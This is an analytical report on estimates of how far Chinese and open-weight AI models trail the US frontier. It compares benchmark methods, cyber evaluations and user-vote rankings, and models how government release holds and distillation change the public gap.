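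Epoch AI has also estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average gap at three months, and for January to May 2026 it put the gap at four. The 2026 estimate uses a generous rule, which counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of many recalculations of the scores, each from a random sample of the test results. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the gap would be six months.

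Epoch AI found a lag of seven months for Chinese models and three months for open models over nearly the same years. Part of the difference is probably due to how it decided when a model had caught up. Some of the rest is due to Meta, whose open Llama models were ahead of China's for parts of 2023 and 2024.

Epoch AI thinks its estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones may be too low, because companies do not always release their best closed models and open models tend to do worse on private tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) did worse than xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), according to *How far behind are open models*.

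### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4

The Commerce Department's standards centre, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used a method from school examinations called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. Here the students are models. The chance that a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* is:

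P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 16 sets of tests. On its scale, a model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task whose difficulty matches its ability, and each additional 200 points of ability triples its odds. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high. The American model closest to DeepSeek V4 in ability was GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

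DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests:

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition maths | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Abstract puzzles | Not public | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | Not public | 78% | 60% | 44% |

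Outsiders cannot rerun the private programming test, which CAISI wrote and had not yet fully described in public. CAISI also belongs to the department that runs the export controls, which has some interest in showing that the United States is ahead. But a developer cannot train a model on questions it has never seen, and CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results. DeepSeek V4 also scored only 32 percent, against GPT-5.5's 71, on cyber challenges that CAISI took from a university's website, although CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from only part of the set. The eight-month figure seems more believable than DeepSeek's two.

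### Cyber abilities

The estimate of four to seven months for cyber abilities comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The low end is based on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The high end is based on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

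AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so open models had been catching up on these tasks before the June 2026 restrictions. However, the latest American models in the comparison are from February. AISI warned that it could not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Kimi K3 was an early test of this. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 scored 32 percent on writing attacks for known flaws in Chrome, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder. In 41 attempts, K3 never ran its own code on the target, which was the most serious result. The best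 American models did so about 20 times. The assessment does not convert these scores into months, and its overall cyber score for K3 has a wide margin of error because it comes from the Chrome test alone.

Z.ai then released GLM-5.3, which it had trained for this kind of work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 at finding known flaws. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of cyber tests and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. AISI's estimate was based on different tests, so the gap had not necessarily widened since then.

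### User votes and everyday tasks

The estimate of the US lead that sounds smallest comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports the Index's finding that in March 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, by 2.7 percent. The points come from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A lead of 400 points on Arena's scale means that voters prefer a model by ten to one. Opus led by about 40 points, so voters would prefer it about 56 percent of the time.

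The percentage means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the same lead would shrink to 1.6 percent. The difference had been only 0.4 percent in February 2025, so 2.7 percent doesn't show that China was catching up. Votes also measure whether people like an answer, and it may not take a frontier model to give an answer they like to an ordinary question. In July Kimi K3 tied GPT-5.6 in Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A week later, the government tests found Kimi K3 far behind in cyber attacks.

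The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an index that gives heavy weight to programming and office tasks and also produces small gaps. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on this index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Using Artificial Analysis scores as of December 3, Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

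Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found open models about 4.4 months behind in the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human would need. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

| Published | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models since 2023 | 3 months |
| After December 2025 | Epoch AI | China and the US since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
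| April 2026 | Stanford, in Caixin Global | User votes | 2.7% |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4, five fields | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models in 2026 | 4 months (6 by a stricter rule) |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
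| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis index | 3 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much depends on the method, because so many people measured it:

| Measure | Closest American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's choice of tests | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
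| Artificial Analysis index | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | Slightly worse than Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
| CAISI's tests | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| ECI | GPT-5 | 8.5 months |

The Artificial Analysis index figure comes from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and the ECI figure is derived from the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026.

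The measured gap between models depends most on the choice of tests. Developers can train for the public tests they know people watch. Chinese models also have uneven strengths. In late 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93 percent to GPT-5's 92 in one maths contest, but 40 percent to GPT-5's 74 on a set of cyber challenges. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* notes that simple multiple-choice questions helped define the frontier in 2023. But nearly every good model now answers such questions correctly, so a comparison that relied on them would find almost no gap.

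The measured gap also depends on how close two scores must be to count as equal. DeepSeek V4 scores 149.2 on the ECI, and the first American model to score higher was GPT-5, with 150.0, which gives the gap of 8.5 months. If scores within a point of each other count as equal, DeepSeek V4 matches GPT-5, and the first better American model is GPT-5 Pro, released two months after GPT-5, which reduces the gap to 6.5 months.

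All these figures measure the gap backward, by how long ago the American frontier was where China is now. The advantage argument depends on how long a new American ability will stay exclusive. Scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese scores and estimated that China would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of about nine to 14 months. The 11-month estimate is twice the backward gap because American models had improved unusually quickly in the spring. It assumes that Chinese scores will keep rising in a straight line, and one very good Chinese release could make it wrong.

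### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose an American company finishes a model on January 1 and a Chinese company matches it on August 1, seven months later. If officials hold the American model back until February 1, the public sees a gap of six months. The American company finishes its next model on July 1, officials hold it until August 1, and the Chinese company matches it the following February 1. The gap is again six months rather than five, because the American company was training its second model while the first was held back.

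In general, if the rival is *G* months behind and officials hold back every domestic release by *d* months, then:

public gap = *G* − *d*

The gap shrinks once, when the holds begin, and then stays at the new level. A one-month hold shortens a seven-month gap by a seventh and a three-month gap by a third. People who disagree about how much a 30-day review matters may therefore just believe different estimates of the gap.

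A 13-day preview like the one for GPT-5.6 (about 0.4 months) would reduce a seven-month gap to 6.6 months and a three-month gap to 2.6. A rival could appear level with the United States only if holds on releases lasted as long as the gap.

During a hold, the developer has the model, and the government and trusted partners may have it too, so the lead in finished models is still *G*. The public gap matters more for foreign sales, because a customer in Brazil cannot buy a model that is waiting for approval. The lead in finished models matters more for military uses, if the armed forces can use those models before release.

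### What would change the arithmetic

The formula assumes that a hold has no effect on development. If it does, the damage accumulates. A hold could slow development through lost revenue and user feedback, or by keeping a developer's own staff from using the model under review. If American development becomes slower by a fraction *s*, the gap after *t* months is roughly:

public gap = *G* − *d* − *st*

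With a hold of one month, the gap would close after:

| Slowdown in American development | Gap of 7 months | Gap of 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never |
| 5% | 10 years | 3 years and 4 months |
| 20% | 2 years and 6 months | 10 months |

So the race-cost argument depends on restrictions slowing development, and even a small slowdown would eventually matter more than the hold. Nobody has published a measurement of this slowdown, *s*. It is probably small for short holds, since a company that has to wait a month can keep selling its previous model and gets most of the new model's revenue later.

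Distillation works in the other direction. A rival that trains on the outputs of the newest American models has to wait for them too. Let *q* be the share of the delay that passes on to the rival, from 0 if it learns nothing from American models to 1 if it can do nothing without them:

public gap = *G* − (1 − *q*)*d*

With *G* = 7, *d* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the public gap is 6.5 months, but the American lead in finished models grows to 7.5 months. At *q* = 1, the public gap doesn't change. The true value of *q* for Chinese companies is unknown and must differ between them, but it is very unlikely to be 0.

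Chinese companies can also hold back releases, which widens the public gap. Axios reported in August that Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. American holds would then narrow the gap by less than the simple formula suggests.

### Release dates before and after June 2026

If the June measures had greatly slowed American releases, the dates should show it. These are the main releases that Epoch AI lists from mid-November 2025 to mid-August 2026:

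| Developer | Before June 2, 2026 | From June 2 to August 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 (December 11), GPT-5.3 Codex (February 5), GPT-5.4 (March 5), GPT-5.5 (April 23) | GPT-5.6 (July 9) |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5 (November 24), Opus 4.6 (February 5), Opus 4.7 (April 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28) | Fable 5 (June 9), Sonnet 5 (June 30), Opus 5 (July 24) |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (November 18), Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 19), Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 19) | Gemini 3.6 Flash (July 21), Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 13) |
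| xAI | Grok 4.20 (February 17), Grok 4.3 (April 17) | Grok 4.5 (July 8), Grok 4.6 (August 12) |
| Meta | Muse Spark (April 8) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July 9), Muse Spark 1.2 (August 5) |

OpenAI took 77 days to go from GPT-5.5 to the public release of GPT-5.6. Its previous five intervals between releases, starting with GPT-5 in August 2025, averaged 52 days. The government preview accounts for 13 of the 25 extra days. But OpenAI had also taken 98 days to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, with no government preview. Anthropic released Opus 5 57 days after Opus 4.8, which was about its usual pace, even though the company had spent part of that time in a dispute with the government.

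The scores give a little more support to a slowdown. Epoch AI found that the American frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, but none of the models released between June 10 and August 13 beat Fable 5's 162.5 points. On that trend, the best model should have reached about 164.5 by August 13, a difference equal to seven or eight weeks of progress. Scaling01 suspected in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models because of legal uncertainty.

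This is the best evidence in the data that the June measures delayed anything, but it is weak. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for a record-setting model in mid-August ran from about 161 to 170 points, so the shortfall is within normal variation. American models had also gone 104 days without a new record in the winter of 2024 to 2025. And if companies were holding back finished models, as scaling01 thought, development itself had not slowed. OpenAI had released its next major model, Astra, by early September.

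Companies' own safety decisions have caused longer delays than the government has. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, according to scaling01, who cites Anthropic's documentation for the model. Selected organisations got access on April 7, and the public got a comparable model, Fable 5, on June 9, 105 days after the February date. The government's delays lasted 13 days for the GPT-5.6 preview and 19 for the Fable shutdown. Some of Anthropic's 105 days went to ordinary product work, and fear of regulation may have influenced the company, but it announced the restricted release in April, two months before the executive order. Some delays to American models would therefore have happened without government action.

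### The use of Chinese models on OpenRouter

Opponents also say that restrictions drive customers to Chinese models. OpenRouter is a useful place to check this, because developers there can reach hundreds of models through one account and easily switch between them.

OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published a study of this traffic, *State of AI*, in December 2025. Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly use, measured in tokens, rose from as little as 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13 percent over the year. Most of the growth came in the second half of 2025. The rise began well over a year before the June order, so the order cannot have started it.

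These numbers are weak evidence about American companies in particular. OpenRouter's customers live around the world, and many are individual programmers who care a lot about price. A large bank that buys Claude or GPT directly from the developer or from a cloud company doesn't appear in the data. Counting tokens also favours cheap models, since people use them for bulk work that they would not pay Anthropic to do.

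Price explains much of the attraction. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the most cost-competitive comparable American model on five of seven tests, by up to 53 percent. But not every good Chinese model becomes popular. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than a twentieth as many downloads from Hugging Face as OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, had at the same age, according to CAISI.

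The June order could still have sped up the switch, but its effect is hard to detect because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day later, as reported in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The new model offered programming abilities similar to those of leading American models for as little as a quarter of the price. If Chinese models gained users that month, some would have come for GLM-5.2 even if Fable 5 had stayed online. Separating the two causes would require comparing what Fable 5's customers did during the 19 days with what similar customers who had never used it did.

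### Did restrictions change the gap?

On June 30, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the American limits could slow innovation and let Chinese rivals win. Kimi K3's release 16 days later seemed to confirm the warning. The table uses Epoch AI's scores to compare K3 with the Chinese models that set records before the limits existed. The last column gives the time since an American company first released a better model.

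| Chinese record-setter | Released | ECI | First American model to score higher | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 1, 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27, 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 31, 2026 | 149.4 | GPT-5 | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 7, 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 |
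| Kimi K2.6 | April 20, 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | May 19, 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |

Most of the narrowing came before June. K3 is only slightly closer to the American frontier than GLM-5.1 was in April, and the gap had already fallen from 7.8 months to 4.6 in a single week that spring, when a slightly better Chinese model passed GPT-5. K3's score is also uncertain, with a 90 percent range from Epoch AI of 154.7 to 159.7 points, which corresponds to a gap of 2.8 to 7.1 months. A restriction that changed the gap by two weeks, or even a month, would not be detectable in data like these.

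K3's position also could not be evidence that a hold had narrowed the gap, because GPT-5.4 Pro, which determines that position, came out in March, before the June measures. Those measures could affect this kind of comparison only once Chinese models reach the level of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

The same data cannot show that chip controls created the gap. Supporters of the controls can point out that China had much less compute and was behind throughout the period, but the gap has both widened and narrowed while the controls were in force. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* describes K3 as the closest open models have been to the frontier since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, and attributes R1's position to how unusually quickly DeepSeek adopted a new method. China could be six months behind because it lacks chips, because it started later or because copying takes about that long.

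The measurements also don't prove that the American restrictions are harmless. The review framework was four months old at the start of December. If the restrictions discourage foreign researchers from taking jobs in California, or lead investors to put less money into data centres, new models would take a year or more to show the effects. By then, the gap would also reflect the November rule on rented chips, China's own export controls and any new training methods either side had found.
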